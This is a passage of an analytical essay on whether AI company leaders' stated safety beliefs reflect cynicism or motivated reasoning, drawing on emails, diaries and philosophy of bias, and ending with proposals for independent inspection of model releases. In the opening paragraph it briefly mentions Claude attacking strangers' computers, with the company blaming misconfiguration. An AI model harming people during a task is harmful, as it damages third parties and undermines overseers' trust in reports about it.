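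Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces Amodei's answer. Amodei regards the computing deals and research spending as ordinary business that predates his call for a slowdown. He defends the changes to the safety policies because the company needed flexibility. He concedes that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better, along with the remark about second place and a letter to Congress that blamed misconfiguration when Claude attacked strangers' computers. Then he offers his own list of acts that helped safety and cost the company money, which he says far outweigh Calvin's. These are some of them, with the 2022 delay added:

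| Act | What Anthropic risked or gave up | How the act might also have helped it |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back Claude in 2022 | The chance to launch before ChatGPT | Time to improve the product |
| Supporting California's 2025 safety law, SB 53 | Political goodwill in Washington | A law that asked for much of what it already did |
| Strict filters on biology questions | Customers with legitimate questions | Less risk of a scandal or a lawsuit |
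| Refusing to sell to companies based in China | Revenue | Less chance for Chinese rivals to copy its models |
| Refusing military terms in 2026 | Government contracts, and customers who hold them | Admiration from staff and the public |
| Delaying its Mythos model because of cyber risks | Early sales | Publicity for a model too powerful to release |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | A share of every owner's holding | Goodwill before the share sale |

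Amodei and Calvin each chose their items knowing how they would look, so counting the items doesn't show who is right. The most informative item is Anthropic's refusal of the military's terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei was still negotiating on 15 February 2026, when he wrote to Emil Michael at the Pentagon that some of the company's intent might have "gotten lost" in the legal drafting (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026). By early March the government had officially designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Nolan, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*, 2026). The contract was worth at most $200 million, little to a company of Anthropic's size, but the designation threatened its business with every firm that supplies the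 military.

In the same month, Anthropic both dropped a promise that might have made it lose the lead and took a serious commercial risk by refusing the Pentagon over surveillance and weapons. A cynic would not have taken that risk, but a motivated believer easily could have, because the refusal did not call into question whether Anthropic should exist or stay at the front. If anything, it strengthened the staff's belief that theirs was the principled company.

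These acts may not have lost money overall. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store within days of the dispute, and Anthropic's value rose by hundreds of billions of dollars during the year. But leaders' sincerity depends on what they expected when they acted. Suppose leaders believed that refusing the Pentagon had a 70% chance of losing the company $10 billion and a 30% chance of gaining it $15 billion. That is an expected loss of $2.5 billion, so refusing would show conviction even if the company ended up gaining money.

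There is independent evidence of what people expected of Anthropic in its early years. In *Understanding Anthropic*, the financial writer Hobart (2026) recalls that he was slow to take the company seriously as a business because it was a more cautious, less commercial breakaway from OpenAI. If investors in general shared his view, the founders were not taking an obvious route to riches when they left in 2021. This argument is weaker for later decisions. By 2026, Anthropic's leaders had seen the company grow for five years while being cautious, so they had reason to expect that the next cautious act would not hurt the business much either.

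Mowshowitz accepts that the acts on Amodei's list were expensive and doubts that any of them was a scheme. He thinks that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did. Despite his doubts, Zarkesh gives the company a great deal of credit for delaying its training run, admitting outside evaluators and moving researchers from capabilities to safety.

### Soares's charge

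Soares argues that Anthropic doesn't behave sensibly even by its own leaders' standards. The leaders say that superintelligence might destroy humanity, that they can't stop the race, and that they can run it more safely than others. Soares has no confident view on whether that could justify building the technology. But he thinks anyone who accepts the responsibility of building it also has a greater responsibility to do everything in their power "to *change the circumstances*" that supposedly force them to race. He calls Anthropic's public communications "slimy" and cites the Cooper interview as an example.

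Critics had noticed a similar gap in January, when Amodei published his essay on AI's risks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought its remedies were more worth reading than its warnings. *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, in the newsletter Transformer, found the warnings and remedies hard to reconcile. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read the essay as affirming a commitment to race on the grounds that others will go ahead anyway. In the essay, Amodei says he prefers light regulation because rules often backfire, sceptics of the risk may be right, and extreme measures provoke a backlash. He also sees a decent chance that much stronger action will eventually be needed.

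These reasons are respectable, but they also favour the rules that would least inconvenience Anthropic. The sacrifices listed do little to answer Soares's charge, because none was an all-out attempt to end the race. Amodei came closer in his essays of September and November 2026, where he called for a general slowdown. A leader with his stated beliefs and no motivated reasoning might have called for one years earlier. But a company that did so in 2023, when its product was a minor chatbot, would have had little influence, which is Amodei's argument for being at the frontier.

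Competition law was a real obstacle to a slowdown, so Amodei's worry about it was more than an excuse for doing nothing. He wrote that companies would need a waiver from it before they could coordinate on pace. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the current name of Musk's AI company) for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down, and that their complaint quoted both men.

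The technology writer Molly White's *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* quotes an analyst who thinks Anthropic's safety arguments work because "to Anthropic, they aren't justifications". The analyst says the company really believes that it alone is concerned enough about superintelligence, and that this belief excuses one decision after another. The result looks to outsiders like a strange mixture of cynicism and naivety. This account fits the record well. Amodei's fear of AI seems sincere and is older than his stake in the company. His confidence in Anthropic's role grew as the company did, while the rules that might have tested that confidence became weaker. Motivated belief in the strategy explains this better than cynicism does, but someone who started with Amodei's view of his rivals, and learned what he thinks he learned, could have made the same choices without bias.

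### Altman and Brockman

Altman's record includes an early private statement of the strategy, which Amodei's lacks. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In public that year he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI did not yet exist, so its money cannot have produced either view.

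But the email was also a pitch. Altman asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, should begin its own AI project, and he was writing to a rich man who feared AI and distrusted Google. The claim that nobody can stop AI was convenient for someone who wanted to build it. Altman's private argument matched his public one, which makes cynicism less likely, but the match would be stronger evidence if he had not been writing to a potential backer.

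In June 2015 Altman sent Musk a five-part plan for an AI lab, which later became an exhibit in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (The Verge, 2026). Researchers would have a large financial upside that did not depend on what they built, to remove some of the conflict of interest. Altman evidently understood that a financial stake can distort judgement. Ten years later, OpenAI's employees were selling billions of dollars of company shares.

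In September 2017, Altman's colleagues Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to him that they did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AI was truly his main motivation and how it connected with his political goals. Their doubts do not establish what his motives were, but they are better evidence than a critic's would be, because Brockman and Sutskever worked with him daily and did not expect the public to read their message.

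Altman's later documents mix safety with competition. In an October 2022 email, which Internal Tech Emails also reproduces, he proposed to OpenAI's board that the company release a free model about as capable as GPT-3 before a rival did. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". He added that OpenAI could probably make a better-aligned model than others would, and that the real risk was small. Someone could want fewer rivals because he thought they were reckless or because he wanted a monopoly, and Altman put the competitive advantage first.

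His reasons for building AI have also become more positive. In 2015 he thought AI was unstoppable. In a 2023 statement of OpenAI's plans, he wrote that stopping its development forever was neither possible nor desirable, because the benefits were so great. By November 2026 he considered it "imperative" to continue. ChatGPT had meanwhile given him evidence that people find AI useful and made him one of the most powerful men in business. Either the evidence or the power could have changed his view.

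OpenAI's record of keeping its promises is poor. In July 2023 it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. Less than a year later it disbanded the team, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI's 2018 charter also committed it to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI has not offered to help Anthropic, though it can argue that the condition has not been met, and the charter leaves that judgment to OpenAI. Its leaders have a strong motive not to see a rival as ahead or trustworthy, because the promise takes effect only when the company admits that the rival is both.

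OpenAI's conduct in the autumn of 2026 counts in Altman's favour. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and he was willing to coordinate without legal protection. But the board that dismissed him in 2023 said he was not "consistently candid" with it, so his statements alone deserve less weight than they would from someone without that history. The record makes it unlikely that he invented his fear of AI, but it doesn't show whether his belief in OpenAI comes from motivated reasoning or is sincere but weaker, and overstated when that helps.

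Brockman's diary is the most private evidence from any leader. In entries from 2017 that Musk's lawyers brought to court, he asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. He also wrote that if they said they were committed to the non-profit and then turned it into a company three months later, it would have been a lie. OpenAI says that Musk's side took the entries out of context. Brockman wasn't writing to impress an audience, so the question about the $1 billion is good evidence that money mattered to him. The other entry shows that he worried about lying, which is not typical of a cynic.

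When OpenAI was starting, Brockman told Musk he wanted it to enter the field as a neutral group and get people talking about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Two years later, Hedley presented the plan for a coalition to avert an arms race. Hedley told The New Yorker for its April 2026 profile of Altman that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and how it could win. This is one man's memory of a meeting nine years earlier, and he was on Amodei's side of a bitter office dispute. If it is accurate, Brockman's aims had narrowed a good deal. He may have come to think that humanity would win if OpenAI did. The diary and the meeting make purely unmotivated belief less plausible in his case, but they can't show whether he had persuaded himself or merely stopped thinking about the larger aim.

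### Musk

Musk warned in 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and helped found OpenAI the next year. According to OpenAI, he sought majority ownership and full control of a proposed for-profit version in 2017, registered a company for it that September, and left when he did not get the terms he wanted. OpenAI was defending itself against his lawsuit when it published this account, but the registration is a matter of record.

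In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month, and a pause would have held back OpenAI while xAI caught up. Critics allege that leaders give warnings that serve their commercial interests, and the letter is the closest example in the leaders' records. But Musk had by then been giving the same warning for nine years, and someone who wanted a pause but doubted it would happen might well have both signed the letter and started a company.

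In June 2025 he said he had dragged his feet on AI because he did not want to make *The Terminator* real, then realised that it was happening whether he took part or not. Given the choice between being a spectator and a participant, he said, "I'd rather be a participant". He thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, since he would at least like to be alive to see it.

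Musk's remark in June 2025 is hardly a defence of the strategy, because he did not claim that the world is safer with him in the race. He has claimed this at other times, arguing that an AI built to seek the truth would be safer than his rivals' models, but the remark suggests that he would have joined the race anyway. Cynicism, in the sense of hiding one's real reasons, therefore does not describe him well on that occasion, since the reasons he gave were bad publicity. His belief that his own choice makes no difference may still be the result of motivated reasoning. That belief is more plausible for an engineer than for someone who can raise billions of dollars and whose decisions affect how fast others move.

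### Hassabis and Zuckerberg

Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. In 2011 Legg put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and in 2023 Hassabis signed a statement saying that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. The public knows little about what Hassabis says in private, because DeepMind has not been through a trial like Musk's.

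The best evidence on Hassabis concerns a changed commitment on military AI. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders got Google to promise that the military would not use DeepMind's technology. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Hassabis co-signed the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. This reasoning suited Google, which wanted defence contracts, but many people with no such interest had also come to accept it as relations with Russia and China got worse. The record weakens the idea that Hassabis invented his fear, but it doesn't show whether he changed his mind or adjusted to his employer's interests.

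Mark Zuckerberg is a poor test case because he has rarely claimed that AI is so dangerous that careful people must build it first. He played down the danger in 2014, when he tried to calm Musk. In 2024 he argued for giving powerful models away, but in July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. His position changed while Meta was spending heavily to catch up and free models were becoming less attractive as a business. His main argument for speed is openly commercial. He said in 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being late to superintelligence would be worse. When a leader's stated reason is his company's interest, the two can't conflict, so his conduct can't show whether some deeper belief about the danger comes from motivated reasoning. Little in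 Zuckerberg's conduct suggests cynicism about the danger, because he has seldom used it as an argument.

### The named rival changes

Several of these leaders defend building AI by pointing to someone worse who might build it. In 2015, Altman pointed to Google. Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI, and by 2026 Amodei mainly cited the threat of authoritarian states, as Google had the year before. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that nobody gave China as a reason when OpenAI began. They suspect that the China argument sounds right as a justification but may have had little to do with why people entered the field. They add that someone who truly dreaded both an AI disaster and China building AI first would at least raise the idea of a treaty.

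Keeping a conclusion after changing the reason for it looks suspicious, but the competition had changed too. In 2015, Google was far ahead, and Chinese companies had nothing comparable to today's models. A leader who had always feared "whoever is reckless and close behind" would have named different rivals at different times. Altman and the other AI chiefs began calling for shared limits in 2026, which partly answers the complaint about treaties, though this came after more than a decade of building.

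### Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation

Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the leaders' behavior more to ordinary human failings than to cynicism. They think the cynical explanation, that leaders believe the world will probably end anyway and they might as well get rich first, is partly true but exaggerated.

One explanation is that people get used to risk. Bridge engineers aim for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is at least 10,000 times as high, for a disaster that could affect everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares are struck that he can smile while giving the number. Whole professions can also get used to risk. For more than two decades, anaesthetists accepted between 1 and 10 deaths per 10,000 patients because the rate looked good beside other medical risks. They then cut it about a hundredfold with simple monitoring standards.

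The comparison with bridges leaves out Amodei's main premise, that others will build AI regardless. An engineer who refuses to build a dangerous bridge prevents the danger. If AI will be built anyway, what matters is how much Anthropic changes the risk, and a person could coherently work on something with a 22% chance of disaster because the chance would otherwise be 25%. Habituation explains the calm tone better than it explains the decision to build AI.

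Another failing is optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI leaders with a contractor who has never built a bridge, has received letters from engineers about specific design faults, and says there is at most a 20% chance of running into trouble. Such a number sounds like a way to admit some risk without alarming anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think starting a company selects for optimists, and that in AI the consequences of being wrong are much worse. A few people in the field have gone further and treated human extinction as acceptable. Musk says Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "specieist" for objecting to it.

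They also suspect that some leaders only half believe their own warnings. What people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they actually expect to happen can differ, and someone can find the argument for catastrophe convincing without anticipating it the way one anticipates traffic when crossing a road. Their example is Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably end the world, but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies". They say the remark has what the economist Bryan Caplan calls a "missing mood", because a man who pictured his friends dead would show grief, horror or a desperate wish to prevent it. They guess that he wanted to sound visionary to people who took the danger seriously and relaxed to everyone else. They add that in 2015 such talk could also attract tens of millions of dollars from funders who believed it more sincerely.

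Tone is poor evidence of belief, since surgeons and soldiers joke about death even though they expect to encounter it. Actions are better evidence, but those of AI company leaders are mixed. Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that he kept guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and had land in California he could fly to, in case of disasters that included an attack by AI. He evidently expected some kind of disaster, though the gas masks suggest he was picturing an ordinary emergency rather than a superintelligence. Amodei's disconnected computer and his team's alarm over GPT-3 are hard to reconcile with half-belief, at least in those years. Musk's wish to be alive to see what happens is more consistent with half-belief, since anyone who vividly expected everyone to die would not describe it as a spectacle.

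Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the founders were the kind of people who could convince themselves that building superintelligence would be fine. The two spoke to many of the founders beforehand and know that these founders had heard the arguments. Some people in 2015 thought the problem might be extremely hard, and "none of them founded OpenAI". This is again the selection of optimists, supported here by first-hand accounts. But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that people who genuinely understood the threat did not start AI companies. That claim can't be tested if founding a company counts as proof that someone did not understand. Amodei is an awkward case for them because he discussed the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, took it seriously enough to hold up his employer's funding, and founded a company anyway. He may have talked himself into it, or he may have understood the argument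 and disagreed with its conclusion about what to do.

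## What a person's motive shows about whether the strategy is right

If someone proved that Amodei had talked himself into founding Anthropic because he wanted to run an AI company, that wouldn't show that Anthropic was making the world more dangerous, just as entirely pure motives wouldn't show that it was making the world safer. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim merely because of how someone came to believe it.

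### Bulverism

In the 1940s the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis named a common version of this mistake Bulverism, after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver. Bulver hears his father make a correct point about triangles and his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man. He concludes that you don't need to refute opponents if you can explain what is wrong with them. "You must show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why," Lewis replied, in a passage reprinted by Futility Closet (2023).

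Lewis's example is a man who believes he has a large bank balance. However long others speculate about whether this is wishful thinking, they can only find out by doing the sum. The man's wishes matter only if his arithmetic is wrong, in which case they may help to explain the error. Lewis also complained that Bulverists think their opponents' beliefs have only causes while their own have reasons, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017).

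Both sides in arguments about AI question their opponents' motives. One person says Amodei warns of danger because doing so helps him sell AI, and another says a critic calls AI hype because she built her career on that claim. Neither remark is evidence about how dangerous AI is.

Nobody can check whether an AI company's strategy is right the way they could check a bank balance against the account books. Listeners therefore have to decide how far to trust the people defending the strategy, and those people's motives matter to that decision.

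### When a belief's origin matters

The philosopher G. A. Cohen worried about this in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, one of his Gifford Lectures. In 1961 he chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting. Philosophers trained at Oxford then tended to think that some statements, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", are true purely because of what the words mean, while those trained at Harvard tended to deny this. Cohen worked hard at the Harvard arguments and rejected them, but he realised that he would probably have accepted them if he had gone to Harvard, where equally able people would have taught him an equally deep case for the other side.

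Cohen thought that people lack good reason to prefer their own view unless they can justifiably believe that their grounds are better than their opponents'. It seems to follow that many of the convictions people grow up with are irrational. He wasn't sure that this argument was sound, but he found it hard to fault. *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, replies that the argument needs more detail, because the worry is immediate only if the other side's reasons really are as strong. Cohen himself allowed that people who grew up believing that the earth is round needn't worry about how they came to believe it, because they can point to overwhelming evidence.

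*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) uses an example to clarify when to worry. You watch a short video, read some data on whether pets help chronically ill old people, and become convinced that they do. The experimenters then tell you that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues, which led all of them to find the data convincing. You can't reason that you must have been in the half without cues because you believe pets help and they do, since that assumes the very thing in doubt. If you are equally likely to be in either half, and people with your belief are right 90% of the time without the cues but only 50% of the time with them, you should be 70% confident that pets help.

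Under Vavova's rule, people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken. The mere possibility of error isn't enough, because then they would have to doubt everything.

Some irrelevant influences on belief do no harm. The philosopher Roger White points out that he would not know that Hume was born in 1711 if he had never studied philosophy. His choice of subject has nothing to do with Hume's birth, but if Hume had been born in 1720, White would presumably have read that date instead. Similarly, an engineer who watched a model pass a safety test would have believed otherwise if it had failed. But she might have come to believe that her company lowers the total risk from AI whether or not it was true. If so, her belief gives other people very little evidence that it does.

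Worsnip argues in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* that a belief's convenience is one sign of motivated reasoning. One of his examples is a billionaire who sincerely believes, for sophisticated reasons, that income tax is theft. The belief suits the billionaire so well that motivated reasoning probably helped produce it. Since motivated reasoning usually involves misjudging the evidence, the billionaire should be less confident in the belief.

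Some philosophers object that people should consider only whether the evidence supports their belief, however convenient it is. Worsnip answers that motivated reasoners can't detect their bias by looking inward. They will sincerely report that the evidence supports their beliefs, so in practice this advice lets them keep those beliefs. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that when people have reason to worry about a belief but not enough to give it up, the worry still gives them a reason to act. The engineer, for example, could ask a critic of her company to go through her reasoning.

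Questioning people's motives can also be morally wrong. Flowerree argues in *When to Psychologize?* that explaining away a sincere person's reasons can wrong them by shutting them out of the discussion. She would allow it only when the listener is in a position to know that the stated reasons are not the real ones. For example, a manager might say he rejected a woman for being loud and aggressive, and then hire a man for the same qualities. Worsnip (2026) replies in *In Defense of Psychologizing* that questioning motives is often the only practical way to criticise a view, because rebutting people's stated reasons can achieve only so much. Shields (2026) would question the motives of people in powerful official positions by default, and hesitate more with everyone else. On his view, the public may be quicker to question Altman's motives than those of a junior engineer at OpenAI.

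Listeners can avoid much of this dispute, because they can give someone's word less weight without accusing them of anything. Similarly, a judge who steps aside from a relative's case isn't necessarily biased.

### Discounting what people say

According to the textbook *Inferring and Explaining*, when we accept what someone tells us, we infer that they say it because they believe it, and that they believe it because it is true. The first inference fails if the speaker is cynical, and the second fails if the belief comes from motivated reasoning. The second can also fail if a company hires only people who already believe in its strategy. Listeners often can't tell which of these has happened, but in each case they should give the speaker's word less weight because the speaker has a stake, and judge any argument they can check on its merits.

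In this example with invented numbers, a listener thinks the strategy is equally likely to be good or bad and hears one person's verdict on it:

| Speaker | Would endorse a good strategy | Would endorse a bad strategy | Listener's confidence after an endorsement | Listener's confidence after a condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Campaigner against AI companies | 5% | 2% | 71% | 49% |
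| Expert with no stake | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |

An employee's endorsement of the company's strategy is almost no evidence that the strategy is right, because the employee would probably have endorsed it even if it were wrong. Condemnation from the same employee is much stronger evidence. The reverse is true for a campaigner against the company, whose endorsement is stronger evidence than their condemnation.

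A biased endorsement is weak evidence for the strategy, not evidence against it. Suppose a listener mistakes an employee for an expert with no stake in the company and becomes 70% confident that the strategy is right. On learning that the employee has a stake, the listener should fall back to 51%, not to 30%. People who say the strategy must be wrong because its supporters are rich mistakenly treat biased support as evidence against it.

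Counting supporters doesn't help much either, because the same company hired them all and gave them similar stakes. Endorsements from 100 employees are therefore only slightly stronger evidence than one employee's. If they were independent, they would together raise the listener's confidence above 99%.

The discount doesn't apply to arguments that listeners can check. When Amodei says that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices, listeners can look up when each rival adopted a practice and whether it had already planned to. Amodei's wealth doesn't change those dates, but it may affect which examples he chooses, so listeners should also look for examples an opponent would have mentioned. If an argument depends on internal tests that only the company has seen, listeners have to trust the speaker, so the discount applies.

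### Critics have motives too

Many people who accuse AI companies of cynicism would gain from being believed, including the investors and chipmakers who allege regulatory capture. Rivals gain if customers think Anthropic is reckless, while Anthropic's investors gain if the public trusts it. A campaigner who came to think Anthropic does more good than harm could lose her salary, her donors and many of her friends. Campaigns also attract pessimists, much as AI companies attract optimists. Participants in the online discussion *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* consider how such biases might affect the theory of AI risk itself.

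People rarely apply this kind of suspicion evenly. They tend to see more bias in others than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross accept that this tendency may flatter people, but they also trace it to the fact that other people's judgements sometimes differ from one's own. If I think I see things as they are, I will suspect that anyone who sees them differently is biased.

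Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the original experiments on the blind spot in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, with 969 people in three studies. Participants again rated themselves as less prone to bias than others, by about one standard deviation. They also thought they had fewer ordinary shortcomings, which the original experiments had not found. The second gap was about a third as large as the first, according to FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, a record of replications that lists the outcome as mixed. Some of the blind spot may therefore come from a general tendency to rate oneself favorably.

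Expertise may not make people better at seeing their own bias. In *Biases in ecological research*, a survey of scientists, respondents thought their own studies were much less at risk of bias than other people's studies in the same field. The gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among those early in their careers. If the same is true in AI, the most eminent people on each side may be the worst at allowing for their own bias.

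Learning about bias can even give people a new way to dismiss their opponents. In the essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls telling his mother about a finding that casts doubt on confident claims. When he added that she must apply the same scepticism to herself, she answered, "This is great! I'm going to use it all the time!"

In three large studies, Wang and Jeon (2020), in *Bias in bias recognition*, found that people attributed more bias to others than to themselves, especially if they strongly believed that such biases exist. The difference faded when people made predictions about themselves and others at the same time, which suggests a possible remedy. Critics who write about Amodei's shares could therefore note, beside each point, what they themselves would lose if he were right.

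Ballantyne (2015) concludes in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that people are so bad at judging bias that they often have no good reason to dismiss opponents as biased. They should therefore let disagreement lower their confidence more often than they would like. This applies to supporters of the strategy who dismiss Yudkowsky because he has spent decades warning about AI, and to Yudkowsky's readers who dismiss everyone who works at Anthropic.

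### Carlsmith's disclosure

In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published an unusually full account of his reasons, doubts and stake in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He had studied the risks of AI at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Communications staff at both organisations saw the post before he published it, but he wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

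The version on the forum LessWrong, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, also includes readers' challenges and some of Carlsmith's replies. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. He thinks it is unusually likely to do useful things that only a leading company can do well, such as sharing evidence of danger from its own models. He believes this outweighs its contribution to the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also says he might work there even if the company did net harm, provided his own work did good.

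He then says several things that don't suit his employer. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and says Anthropic itself could play an important part in that. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any of them try. The only viable justification he sees is that someone else may build it anyway, and he notes that even this can be a bad excuse for people who just want to be involved. He also wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out of the race if that became the right choice.

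Under the rule for listeners, Carlsmith's verdict that Anthropic does more good than harm adds little, because almost any new recruit would say the same. His statements about the danger and the lack of a plan are more informative, since they could embarrass his employer. But he had published much of his thinking about the danger before he joined, so his statements don't show that he learned anything alarming inside the company.

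A reader named Adam asked why Carlsmith, who would help evaluate Claude, was willing to take shares that might lose a lot of value if he found Claude unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but planned to accept the shares for now and keep reconsidering. He wanted the money partly to give away and partly for himself, including for freedom, helping his family and perhaps having children.

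Another Anthropic employee wrote that when arguing for things that would cost the company money, "I don't notice this weighing on my decisionmaking basically at all". A reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to be convinced, and thought that friends, status and a secure job were stronger sources of bias than shares. The experiments with advisers seem to support both the reader and the employee, since advisers underestimated their own bias and the form of their pay made no clear difference to it.

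Carlsmith's disclosure lets readers see which of his statements to discount, though it doesn't remove his bias, and he doesn't claim that it does. It shows that someone can work at Anthropic without endorsing everything it does. It also gives readers a dated record of his views from before he had any shares. If he is much more confident in Anthropic in 2028, they can ask what evidence changed his mind. A change alone would not prove bias, since he has said that he doesn't want to rule out moving closer to his colleagues' views.

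Frankness also carries the risk that readers will trust a candid person so much that they discount his views too little. Carlsmith writes that he aspires to admit it and leave if he concludes that joining was a mistake. But that aspiration depends on his own later judgement, which the shares and his colleagues might distort. A promise to resign if a particular event occurred, with someone else deciding whether it had, would protect him better.

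### What each explanation means for oversight

Cynics know the truth, so penalties and exposure can change what they do. Rules that protect whistleblowers and require companies to keep their records make it more likely that a lie will be discovered. These rules are less effective with motivated believers, because their private messages show only that they mean what they say.

Penalties for causing harm also work poorly on motivated believers, because they expect little harm. Suppose releasing a model would earn a company $500 million but carry a 20% chance of causing a disaster, for which the fine is $10 billion. A cynical executive who knows the true risk expects to lose $2 billion in fines and holds the model back. A motivated believer who has come to think the risk is 1% expects to lose only $100 million and releases it. A $10 billion fine for releasing the model without an outside inspection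 would deter both, because both know whether an inspection took place.

Motivated believers need checks that don't depend on their own judgement when they are tempted. Before a company sees any test results, it can decide which ones would stop a release, while it doesn't yet know which rule will suit it. But the company must not be able to rewrite the rule later by itself. Anthropic promised in advance to pause, and dropped the promise when it became more likely to have to keep it. A regulator or an independent board could hold the power to change such a rule, and would sometimes need to use it, since a rule written in 2026 may make no sense for the models of 2028.

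People whose belief in the strategy doesn't come from motivated reasoning respond to evidence, so the best way to influence them is to produce some and show it to them. They may still be wrong, particularly if they joined the company because they were unusually optimistic. A sincere mistake about a dangerous model does as much damage as a lie, so even a company full of such people needs someone to check its work. An inspection takes some of their time and may catch an error.

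Independent inspection by people who can block a release is therefore useful whatever the company's motive. In Clifford's example, it would have kept the ship in port whether the owner was lying about its condition or had talked himself into trusting it. Protecting staff who report problems also helps, because they may notice a lie, a rationalisation or an honest error. Both safeguards work best when outsiders can see the evidence without relying on the company's summary.

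Changing how companies pay people would help less. Carlsmith considers paying all staff, or only safety staff, in cash instead of shares. Cash would remove one reason to protect the share price, but employees would still have salaries, friends and reputations to protect. If safety staff gave up their shares without compensation, people who care about money would have more reason to work on making models more powerful instead.

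Inspectors can have stakes of their own. Auditors were more willing to approve a company's accounts when they imagined that the company had hired them, so AI companies should not choose or pay their own inspectors. A government that chooses or pays them may also want its own country's companies to win. Publishing the inspectors' methods, and as much of their evidence as is safe, would let both critics and supporters of the companies check the inspectors' work.
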